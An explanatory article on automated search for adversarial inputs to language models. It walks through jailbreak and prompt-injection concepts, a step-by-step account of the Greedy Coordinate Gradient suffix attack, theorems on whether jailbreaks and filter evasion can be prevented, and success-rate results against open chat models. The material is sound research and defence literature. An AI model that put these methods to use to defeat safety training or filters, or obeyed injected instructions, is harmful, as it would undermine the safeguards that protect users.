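# Adversarial Inputs to Language Models Found by Automated Search

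## What an adversarial input is and why finding one is a search problem

An adversarial input to a language model is text chosen to make the model behave in a way its developer or user does not want. Some adversarial inputs read like ordinary writing, such as a made-up scenario in which a chatbot answers a request it should refuse, or a line hidden in a web page that diverts an assistant from its user's task. Others are strings of word fragments and punctuation that mean nothing to a human reader. People write most of the readable inputs, while algorithms find the strings by trying many candidates, scoring each one and keeping the best. Older work, mostly on image recognition, uses the term "adversarial example".

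### What the model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats with the longer sequence until the reply is complete. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the next-token probability as p(next token | tokens so far). The probability of a whole phrase is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end.

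In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) note that a model trained only on internet text does not follow instructions well and reproduces the bias and profanity of its training data. Developers therefore train it further. In instruction tuning, they show it tasks with descriptions of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The model's refusals come from this further training.

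A developer might train a shop's chatbot never to write poems about cheese. When a customer asks for one, the trained model's first token is very likely to be "Sorry" and very unlikely to be "Sure". But the model can still write poems, and it still has whatever it learned about cheese. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, accordingly describes attackers who try to "recover or re-enable" capabilities that developers meant to curb.

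### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants an answer that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material that the model will read while working for someone else. NIST notes that the victim is often the user. NIST also counts some attacks by the user as "direct" prompt injections, while Carlini and colleagues use the term only for third-party attacks.

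*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the usual example of a recruiter's software that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it. The model may comply, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and only predicts the next one. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly separate. David C doubts that language models will ever have as complete a fix.

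The two settings differ mainly in the constraints they put on the search. A user who attacks a chatbot in private can send gibberish, since nobody else needs to read it, while injected text may have to go unnoticed in an email or document. In both cases the attacker controls only part of what the model reads, and cannot change the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) or the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next.

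### Turning an attack into a number

To search for an adversarial input, an algorithm needs to measure how close a failed attempt came to working. The chatbot's visible reply is a poor measure, because thousands of failed attempts produce much the same refusal. Search methods usually pick a target text instead and compute the probability the model assigns to it given the input. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower loss means the target is more likely.

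With the cheese chatbot, the target might be "Sure, here is a poem about cheese". Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 and, once it has written "Sure", gives the rest of the phrase 0.5. The product is 0.0005 and the loss, in natural logarithms, is 7.6. The attacker then changes one token of the prompt, and the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.01. The loss drops to 5.3, so the algorithm keeps the change, even though a customer would notice nothing because nearly every reply would still be a refusal. When the probability of "Sure" reaches 0.6, the loss is 1.2 and the chatbot writes the poem more often than not.

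The target covers only the opening of the reply because the rest tends to follow. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with the unwanted text continues producing it without further interference. Targeting a complete answer would also restrict the search to one of many wordings that would work. Zou and colleagues noticed that a very short target, such as "Sure", may lead the algorithm to an input that changes the subject, since a model also answers "Sure" to a request for a joke. Their targets therefore repeat the request.

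Someone who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers inside the network, can compute both the loss and its gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly. This is called weight access, or a white-box attack, and it is possible on any model whose developer publishes the weights. An attacker with query-only access (a black-box attack) can only send prompts and read what comes back. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, and gives testing against the worst case as the main reason for studying white-box ones. Some services fall between the two because they return token probabilities along with the text, which lets an attacker work out a loss, or part of one, without a gradient.

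The division is also imperfect, because an attacker can run the search on a model with public weights and send the resulting input to a closed model. If the input works on the closed model, it transfers.

### From images to text

The idea of an adversarial input is older than chatbots. NIST traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Those filters were linear, meaning that they added up weighted evidence from the words in a message. Nonlinear classifiers turned out to be vulnerable too, although *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, describes a popular hope that they would hold up better. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) used gradients to get past several widely used kinds of classifier, including neural networks. Two researchers then used the same attack to show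 that nonlinear detectors of malicious PDF files also failed, though they had expected one such detector to resist.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it, and for every image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Searching was much more effective than adding random noise. A network still labeled 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but its accuracy fell to 0% under searched changes about one-sixteenth as large. The paper describes the failures as "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, with error rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

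In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation for why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. If a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can shift every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the total moves by ε × m × n. This can be large even when no single pixel changes noticeably, because n is large and every shift pushes the total in the same direction. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work, with the gradient in place of the weights. One gradient step was enough to change a well-known network's label for a photograph, with each pixel shifted by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record.

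They also tried the obvious defence, adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacks against it. On digits, this cut one type of network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. Image classifiers are still vulnerable. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the same problem, in which a network mislabels a picture of a panda after a change people can't see.

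This method is harder to apply to text. Gradient descent works by taking many small steps, and while a pixel can become very slightly brighter, a token can only be replaced by another token. The model does turn each token into a list of numbers, and a gradient exists for those numbers, but following it usually leads to a list that belongs to no token, so it can't be entered as text. A second obstacle, described in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), is that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences. A third, described in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), is that readers notice changed words, and a changed word may change the meaning, in which case a new label from the classifier is not an error.

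*HotFlip* (2017) used the gradient only as a guide to which token swaps looked promising, an idea that gradient-guided attacks on chatbots later adopted. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) used a different technique to reduce a text classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5% while staying close to the meaning of the original sentences. Jailbreaking is easier in one respect, because the attacker has no original sentence whose wording or meaning must be preserved. But the attacker still has to search a very large number of possible token swaps.

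### How large the search is

A common attack leaves the user's request alone and adds a suffix, a short run of tokens that the algorithm can change. If the suffix has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible suffixes. Testing a billion of them every second would take about 10^81 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10^18 seconds.

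The algorithm starts from an arbitrary suffix and improves it one token at a time, rather than trying every possible suffix. Even so, each of the 20 positions could take any of the 32,000 tokens, which makes 640,000 possible swaps at every step, and the only exact way to learn the loss of a swap is to run the model on it. Zou and colleagues ran their search for 500 steps and tested 512 swaps at each, for a total of 256,000 candidates, fewer than half the swaps available at a single step. The search succeeded often enough to make the paper famous, so the order in which an algorithm tries candidates evidently matters far more than how many it tries.

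### What people write and what algorithms find

People who write jailbreaks by hand try to trick or persuade the model much as they would a person. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which collected tactics from jailbreaks in circulation, found that role play, fictional characters and coded language were among the most common themes. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts persuasive jailbreaks by tactic, such as an appeal to authority, an appeal to emotion or false urgency. NIST gives two broad reasons why such prompts work. Some create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put the request in a form that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or an uncommon language.

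A person can invent all of these because a person can see why they might work. Nobody would think of a typical searched suffix, which contains no argument or scenario. A procedure produced it by keeping whichever swap lowered the loss. Carlini and colleagues say they made no effort to keep their own searched inputs meaningful. Someone might foresee a new role-play by thinking about how people deceive one another, but it would be hard to foresee a searched suffix that way.

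The two families overlap. A search can penalize unnatural text, and NIST describes systems in which one language model writes readable jailbreaks for another while a third judges the results, without human involvement. Algorithms can also look for a universal suffix, meaning one that works on many different requests, and people share templates that do the same. Researchers have run contests to see whether people or algorithms break more defences.

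### One input against all inputs

The standard measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack produces the unwanted behaviour. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a hypothetical example to show that a new jailbreak method scoring 65% may not be better than an old one scoring 40%, because the two rates may not be comparable. They find that work on jailbreaks often makes comparisons like that of survival after two years on one drug with survival after three years on another. For example, two studies may allow different numbers of attempts per request. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts scores 1% if each request gets one attempt, but about 63% if each gets a hundred independent attempts and a single success counts.

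A judge must also decide what counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues note that defining unsafe output as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" would be precise but worthless. Two success rates are comparable when they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it properly. Many published pairs don't meet both conditions.

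Even a well-measured rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried. An attacker needs only one input that works, while the defender has to handle every input, including those nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a defence stopped all but one in 10^60 of the possible 20-token suffixes. About 10^30 working suffixes would remain, and an attacker would never find one by drawing suffixes at random, but a guided search could. Lists of forbidden phrases do badly for a related reason. David C warns that there are endless ways to reword an attack around them. Many systems add a classifier, a separate model that blocks prompts or replies it classifies as harmful, but the attacker can make getting past the classifier part of the search.

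A static test, which runs a fixed list of known attacks against a defence, can therefore greatly overstate how well the defence works. A harder test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tailors the search to it. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences after weak tests and then seeing stronger attacks break them. Carlini and colleagues stress that a failed search doesn't prove safety, because the search may have been too weak to find an adversarial input that exists. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. According to NIST, no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and the theorems that have begun to appear set limits on what common defences can do.

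## Mathematical results on whether adversarial inputs can be eliminated

Most theorems about adversarial inputs to language models show that, under stated conditions, such an input must exist or must get past a given kind of defence. The conditions matter as much as the conclusions, and some are hard to meet.

### A small bad component that a prompt can bring out

A language model gives every text a probability, and it is always possible to write such probabilities as a weighted average of two others. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use this to split a model P into an ill-behaved part, P−, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, P+, with the remaining weight:

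P(text) = α × P−(text) + (1 − α) × P+(text)

For the shop chatbot that should never write poems about cheese, P− writes like an assistant that produces them gladly and P+ like one that declines. Training can make α tiny. But α is the weight before anyone has typed anything, and a prompt changes it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved part against the well-behaved one after a prompt are:

α / (1 − α) × P−(prompt) / P+(prompt)

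If P− is far more likely than P+ to produce the text of the prompt, the weight shifts towards P−.

The theorem requires α to be above zero. It also requires the ill-behaved part, P−, to keep behaving badly after any prompt. Wolf and colleagues score sentences from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the average score of P− must never rise above some negative number γ. Finally, P− and P+ must stay distinguishable. In a text drawn from P−, each further sentence must increase the logarithm of P−(text) / P+(text) by more than a fixed amount β on average. Under these conditions, for any small ε, some prompt of (1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

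To prove this, Wolf and colleagues draw the prompt from P−, one sentence at a time. The logarithm of the ratio grows by more than β per sentence on average, so for at least one possible text the growth must match or exceed that average. Once the ratio is large enough to offset the small α, the well-behaved part contributes almost nothing to the next sentence, and the model behaves like P−.

Suppose α is 10^-6 and every sentence adds exactly one unit to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). The log-odds start at −13.8, so after 14 sentences they pass zero, where the two parts have equal weight. For the ill-behaved part to have 99% of the weight, the odds must be 99 to 1, which is a log-odds of 4.6. The attacker therefore has to add 13.8 + 4.6 = 18.4 units, which takes 19 sentences. If the developer makes the ill-behaved part a million times rarer, at α = 10^-12, the log-odds start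 at −27.6 and reaching 99% takes 33 sentences, 14 more than before.

Some common precautions also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't rule out the attack. If the developer samples n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (ln n)/β more sentences, or about 7 for a thousand replies when β = 1. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the model's context and favours P+, so the attacker has to outweigh the refusals too.

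Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Meta's Llama models. Nobody can extract the true P− from a model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. For behaviours such as disagreeableness, β was between 5 and 20 units per sentence and ln 1/α was between 18 and 30, which puts α between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Prompts drawn from the stand-in made a Llama 2 chat model behave badly within a few sentences, close to the three that a fit to the formula predicted. In the version without safety training, β was about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from other behaviour, which would offset part of the benefit.

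Wolf and colleagues describe the theorem as covering any behaviour that the model has some chance of showing, but the proof also requires the model to contain a part that goes on behaving badly sentence after sentence. A model that wrote a bad sentence once in a million, at random, whatever came before, would have no such part, and no prompt could raise its chance of behaving badly. The theorem also doesn't apply if training removes such a part altogether, or teaches the model to refuse however much bad text comes first. Wolf and colleagues leave to future work the question of how well real models fit the mixture picture, though their Llama experiment is evidence that one model from 2023 fitted it reasonably well.

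### Harmful replies that stay possible after training

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on a persistent bad component. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query about it, such as "Tell me how to". The attacker may reword the query but must keep the concept. For each concept, the model has n possible replies, some harmful, some safe and a few irrelevant. Its response to a prompt is a point whose n coordinates are the probabilities of these replies. The point is in the harmful zone if the harmful replies have a combined probability of at least p. Su and colleagues want p to be very small because an attacker who can keep asking needs only about 1/p attempts to get one harmful reply.

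They assume that safety training makes harmful replies less likely but not impossible. As evidence, they cite other researchers who got varied harmful replies from leading models just by changing how the program picks tokens. They attribute this to the usual training method, which penalizes a model for drifting away from its earlier version. Under this penalty, any reply the earlier version could give remains possible, even if its probability falls close to zero.

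Su and colleagues' second assumption is that an attacker, by rewording the query, can move the model's point at most ε towards the harmful zone. This limits the effect of the rewording, whereas research on images limits the size of the change.

The proof works by measuring how much of the space remains out of the attacker's reach. When the list of replies is long, the space has many dimensions, and nearly all of the safe zone can lie close to its border. For a model drawn at random from those that the training process might produce, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least:

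1 − c × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and the value of a increases with the number of harmful replies. The factor c measures how densely training places models in the region the attacker cannot reach, compared with an even spread over the whole space.

Suppose there are 1,001 possible replies, 101 of them harmful, and p is 10%. Ignoring constant factors, a is then 0, and an attacker with ε = 0.05 can reach the harmful zone from all but about 6% of the space. With 10,001 replies, 1,001 of them harmful, the share of the space from which the attacker can't reach it drops to about 1 in 3.5 million.

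However, safety training is meant to concentrate models in the safest region, rather than spread them evenly. If c is 20 in the smaller example, the formula gives 1 − 20 × 0.057, which is below zero and so guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaking is likely unless training has concentrated the models in an "extremely safe area". They named the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", which omits this exception, although it is the case developers are aiming for. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can find rewordings with the required effect, so it doesn't show how hard they are to find.

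Su and colleagues used their analysis to change the training method. For harmful prompts, their version measures the model's drift from the earlier model's replies to a safer variant of the prompt, so training pulls the model less towards harmful replies. Averaged over direct requests and ten kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 42% to 37% on one set of test requests and from 28% to 21% on another.

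### Filters that are weaker than the model

A developer who can't remove a behaviour from the model may try to block the prompts that trigger it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on prompt classifiers, called filters. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of the paper. The result applies to filters that run much faster than the model, as most real ones do to limit cost and delay, cannot access the model's weights while filtering, and let nearly all innocent prompts through.

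The proof relies on the time-lock puzzle, which Ron Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future". Anyone can open such a puzzle, but only after a set amount of computation. In one design, the solver squares a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a second, very large number. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed this up. The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers whose product is the large number.

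A powerful model has time to open a message locked in this way, while a fast filter has to decide before it could finish. Ball and colleagues prove that prompts with locked messages can look just like innocent ones to any filter fast enough to be covered by their theorem. A filter that told them apart would have to break the puzzle early, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. The proof also requires the innocent prompts to vary enough for a hidden message to blend in.

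The theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that no fast filter can protect. The proof uses a model built specifically to look for locked messages, open them and obey them. In 2025 Ball and colleagues conceded that this behaviour "may" be contrived, but replied that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. Their example was a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed an academic curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The 2026 version adds that an outside body imposing a filter can't see inside the models, so its filter would have to work for all of them, which a single counterexample rules out.

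The second reply is convincing for a regulator who distrusts the developer, but less so for a developer who knows that nobody designed the model to look for locked messages. However, Ball and colleagues also ran small experiments in which ordinary models understood some harmful prompts that their filters had missed. The theorem doesn't show that any particular commercial model is impossible to protect with a fast filter. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the results by concluding that they hold for any filter-based system.

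This theorem also doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone who had such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would then have to make the filter itself safe. A variant of the theorem covers stronger filters, including any that run in polynomial time (roughly, any that are practical to run), but only if the model cooperates with the attacker using a secret or public key.

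Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about the limits of filters that read the model's replies. It holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, provided that nobody can work out in a reasonable time whether a reply is harmful. Their example is a complex business plan that would quietly exclude certain kinds of client. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. The cheese shop, for example, could check each reply for a poem about cheese.

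### Inputs that exist but are too hard to find

Cryptography, which hides adversarial inputs from the defender in the filtering proof, can also hide them from the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) start from any classification task in which small changes to an example can fool the classifier. They attach a short digital signature to every example and build a new classifier that rejects any example whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters an example must then forge a signature for the altered version. Such a signature exists, and an attacker with unlimited time could find it by trying every possibility, but an attacker with realistic computing power can't find it unless standard cryptography fails.

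The classifier therefore has many adversarial inputs that nobody can find in practice. In a second construction, the classifier must label every input. An attacker with unlimited computing power makes it wrong about half the time, no better than guessing between two labels, while a realistic attacker almost never succeeds. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If such a gap between the two attackers exists in a task whose examples are easy to generate, then some computational problems must be hard on average. This kind of defence therefore requires hardness assumptions.

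Garg and colleagues designed their tasks to make the proof work, and it is not known whether natural tasks behave the same way. Photographs, for example, don't come with signatures. A developer could require signatures on documents from known senders, but a chatbot is supposed to accept sentences that nobody has approved in advance.

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves a result that favours the attacker. If the n coordinates of each example are statistically independent and a classifier already makes errors on a fixed share of such examples, an efficient algorithm can find adversarial versions by changing a number of coordinates proportional to √n. For an example with 10,000 coordinates, that means changing on the order of 100. The words of a sentence are far from independent, so this result doesn't carry over to language models.

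Computational hardness can also keep a defender from finding a robust classifier that exists. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) considers several explanations for why every known classifier was vulnerable, including that no robust classifier exists, that finding one takes too much data, and that finding one takes too much computation. It proves that the computational explanation is possible, at least for a broad class of learning algorithms. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) then constructed a task for which some classifier withstands changes about as large as the examples themselves, but no efficient algorithm can learn such a classifier if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. A developer's failure to train a robust model is therefore weak evidence that no robust model exists.

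For language models, the theorems about existence are the less surprising ones, because there are about 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes and it would be remarkable if none of them worked. Finding one depends on being able to detect partial progress, such as a small drop in the loss after each good token swap. Someone trying to forge a digital signature can't search this way, because a nearly correct forgery fails just as a random one does. Wolf and colleagues found working prompts by sampling from a copy of the model that they had trained to misbehave, but training such a copy normally requires access to the weights.

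### Newer theorems

Several proofs from 2026 extend the impossibility results to other defences. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study wrappers, which are programs that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. They prove that a continuous wrapper (one that gives similar prompts similar rewrites) cannot both leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every outcome safe.

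A simplified case shows why. The prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, where each point's position is its harm score and anything below 0.5 is safe. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe. The general proof applies the same reasoning to any connected space of prompts.

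The failure in this example is harmless, because the wrapper could move every point above 0.5 into the safe range and fail only on the one prompt exactly at the limit. To prove that a whole region of unsafe prompts gets through, Bhatt and colleagues must assume that the harm score rises too steeply near the limit for the wrapper to compensate. They report signs of this in two of the three models they tested. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so any doubt is about how much the theorem covers. They say it doesn't cover safety training, filters on replies, or any filter that simply blocks some prompts, since blocking isn't continuous. They also have a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must give some different prompts the same rewrite, which matters little if those prompts would all have led to the same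 refusal.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model itself. Its theorem concerns functions so smooth that their values on any small region determine their values everywhere. If a model of this kind follows one rule exactly on a region of harmful inputs, it must follow the same rule on benign inputs. The proof applies only to models that follow a rule exactly. A curve this smooth can't equal 0 along one stretch and 1 along another, but it can come within a billionth of both, which would be close enough for a developer's purposes.

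*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives an argument about prompt injection that does not assume smoothness. Suppose an AI assistant receives an email requesting a travel refund and claiming that the head of department has approved it. If the assistant can't check the approval, a true claim and a forged one look identical, so it must act with the same probability, q, in both cases. It therefore blocks an honest request with probability 1 − q and obeys a forged one with probability q. For example, an assistant that acts on 90% of such emails would refuse 10% of the honest requests and carry out 90% of the forged ones.

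The assistant avoids the dilemma if it can verify the claim, for example by asking the user or checking a digital signature. So Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that their theorem doesn't prove that indistinguishable cases will always exist, though they expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision. Convincing false claims were also easy to find in their tests. An attacking model that could revise its emails got an assistant to send a message without permission in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimized emails.

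Security can be proved for some systems that restrict what the model may do. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that keeps to a plan fixed before it reads any untrusted text, to determine whether an injection could make the real agent leak more. It proves some of its 25 example agents secure and the others insecure. Restrictions on an agent's abilities must take effect before it reads any untrusted text, because the model may act on an injection at any time afterward. The security guarantees limit the damage an injection can do, even if the model doesn't resist every adversarial input. They don't extend to agents in which the model chooses every action as it goes, since those agents have no fixed plan to compare against.

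## Experiments with access to the model's weights

The theorems give little indication of how long it takes to find a working input, but someone who has the model's weights can find out by running a search. Since 2023 the standard search has been Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the algorithm Zou and colleagues used in their attack. Researchers had developed most of its parts earlier, to fool classifiers and to study what models had learned.

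### Forerunners

*HotFlip* attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them by topic. The loss here measures the classifier's error, so the attacker wants to raise it. The classifier receives each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, with 1 for the actual letter and 0 for the others. Replacing an "a" with a "b" lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The gradient estimates the effect of each entry on the loss, so the estimated effect of the swap is the gradient at "b" minus the gradient at "a". If these are 1.5 and 0.2, the estimated rise in the loss is 1.3.

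One forward run of the network and one backward run, which computes the gradient, are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap in the text. Exact values would take a separate forward run for each swap. An attack using these estimates made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the news stories with at least 90% confidence. In one story, changing a single letter in the word "mood" changed the label from world news to science and technology. People sorted the altered stories with a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for the originals. Swapping whole words was much harder because the new word had to keep the meaning, and under strict rules about this, the attack worked on only 2% of a set of film reviews.

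In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) dropped the rules about meaning and looked for a few words that would work in front of any input. Their algorithm starts from a filler such as "the the the" and uses the gradient, averaged over a batch of inputs, to replace the filler words one after another. Three words found this way, placed in front of positive film reviews, cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. The same method made GPT-2, an early text-generating model, produce offensive text regardless of what the user wrote next. However, GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse to produce such text.

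The next step, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), was meant to find out what a model had learned from its training text, not to attack it. The researchers tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions. The answers depended heavily on the wording, so they used an algorithm to search for extra tokens that brought out the right answer. The algorithm used the gradient to shortlist tokens for one position in the prompt, ran the model with each of them, and kept the one that worked best. With searched prompts, the model RoBERTa classified film reviews correctly 91.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers had written. On questions about facts, searched prompts produced the right answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier prompts. Many of the searched prompts looked like nonsense, and Shin and colleagues note that people would have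 been unlikely to come up with them by intuition.

### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG lowers the loss on a target text, such as "Sure, here is a poem about cheese", by changing a suffix that follows the user's request. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, each step goes as follows.

1. The algorithm runs the model on the request, the current suffix and the target, then computes the gradient. This gives one number for each of the 32,000 tokens at each of the 20 positions, or 640,000 numbers.
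2. At each position it shortlists the 256 tokens whose numbers predict the largest drop in the loss. That leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It draws 512 of these swaps at random and runs the model on each of the resulting suffixes to get their exact losses.
4. It replaces the current suffix with the best of the 512, and returns to the first step.

A model normally looks up each token's list of numbers in a table, and a lookup has no gradient. The first step gets its gradient by multiplying a one-hot vector by the table instead. *ADAPT* (2026) explains that this gives the same list.

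Suppose the cheese chatbot's loss on the target is 4.0, which means the target has a probability of 1.8%. The gradient predicts that swap A will lower the loss by 1.2 and swap B by 0.9, so an algorithm that used only the gradient would choose A. When GCG runs the model on both, the loss is 4.3 with A and 3.1 with B. It therefore keeps B, which raises the target's probability to 4.5%, whereas A would have reduced it to 1.4%.

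The prediction for A was wrong because a gradient is reliable only for very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The gradient is still good enough to pick out 5,120 promising swaps from 640,000. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) also describes using the gradient only to find candidates and the exact loss to choose among them. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search algorithms given equal computing power. The one that skipped the exact check and took the swap ranked first by the gradient did significantly worse than all the others.

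GCG compares the 512 candidates with one another but not with the current suffix. If every candidate has a higher loss than the current suffix, the algorithm still adopts the one with the lowest loss. This may help it escape a local minimum, but the last suffix isn't always the best, so an attacker has to keep a record of the best one so far.

GCG's loop differs from AutoPrompt's only in where it runs its exact checks. AutoPrompt chooses one position first and runs them all there, while GCG spreads them over the whole suffix. If the chosen position has no good swap, AutoPrompt makes no progress in that step.

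### Searching between the tokens

Another family of methods, called continuous relaxation, avoids swapping tokens for most of the search. These methods use the gradient to adjust lists of numbers that don't correspond to any token, and they tend to fail when they have to convert those lists back into tokens. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which replacing each optimised list with the nearest real token badly damaged the result.

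Rounding to the nearest real token after every small step creates a different problem, because the search can get stuck at its starting token. Suppose there are two tokens, at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and the search starts at 0 and moves 0.1 towards 1 at each step. If it rounds every time, it always returns to 0. PEZ, the algorithm by Wen and colleagues, keeps the unrounded position in memory. It computes each gradient at the nearest real token but applies the change to the unrounded position. After six steps, the unrounded position is 0.6, so the nearest token is now 1 and the prompt changes.

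PEZ did well at the harmless task of finding a short prompt that would make an image generator reproduce a given picture. On one collection of images, its 8-token prompts scored 0.697 for similarity. A specialised tool scored 0.707, but it needed about 77 tokens and a large bank of phrases collected by people. PEZ's prompts mixed real words with gibberish. One, for a picture of a camp under the night sky, included "milkyway" and "campfire".

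*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* describes GBDA, a method that gives every token a probability at each position. The model receives a blend of token embeddings weighted by these probabilities, for example 70% of the embedding for "cheese" plus 30% of the embedding for "bread". The search uses the gradient to adjust the probabilities, and random noise pushes the blends towards single tokens. The attacker then samples several texts from the final probabilities and tests each one, because some fail even when the loss on the blends is low.

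### Results from 2023

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the first test, each method had to make the model write an exact text it would normally avoid. In the second, it had to find a separate suffix for each of 100 requests that the model should refuse, and any real attempt to comply counted as a success. In the third, it had to find a single suffix for 25 such requests, and the researchers then tried it on 100 new ones. Each method used 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps. The table gives success rates in percent.

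| Model | Method | Exact text | Separate suffix per request | One suffix, same 25 requests | One suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
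| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

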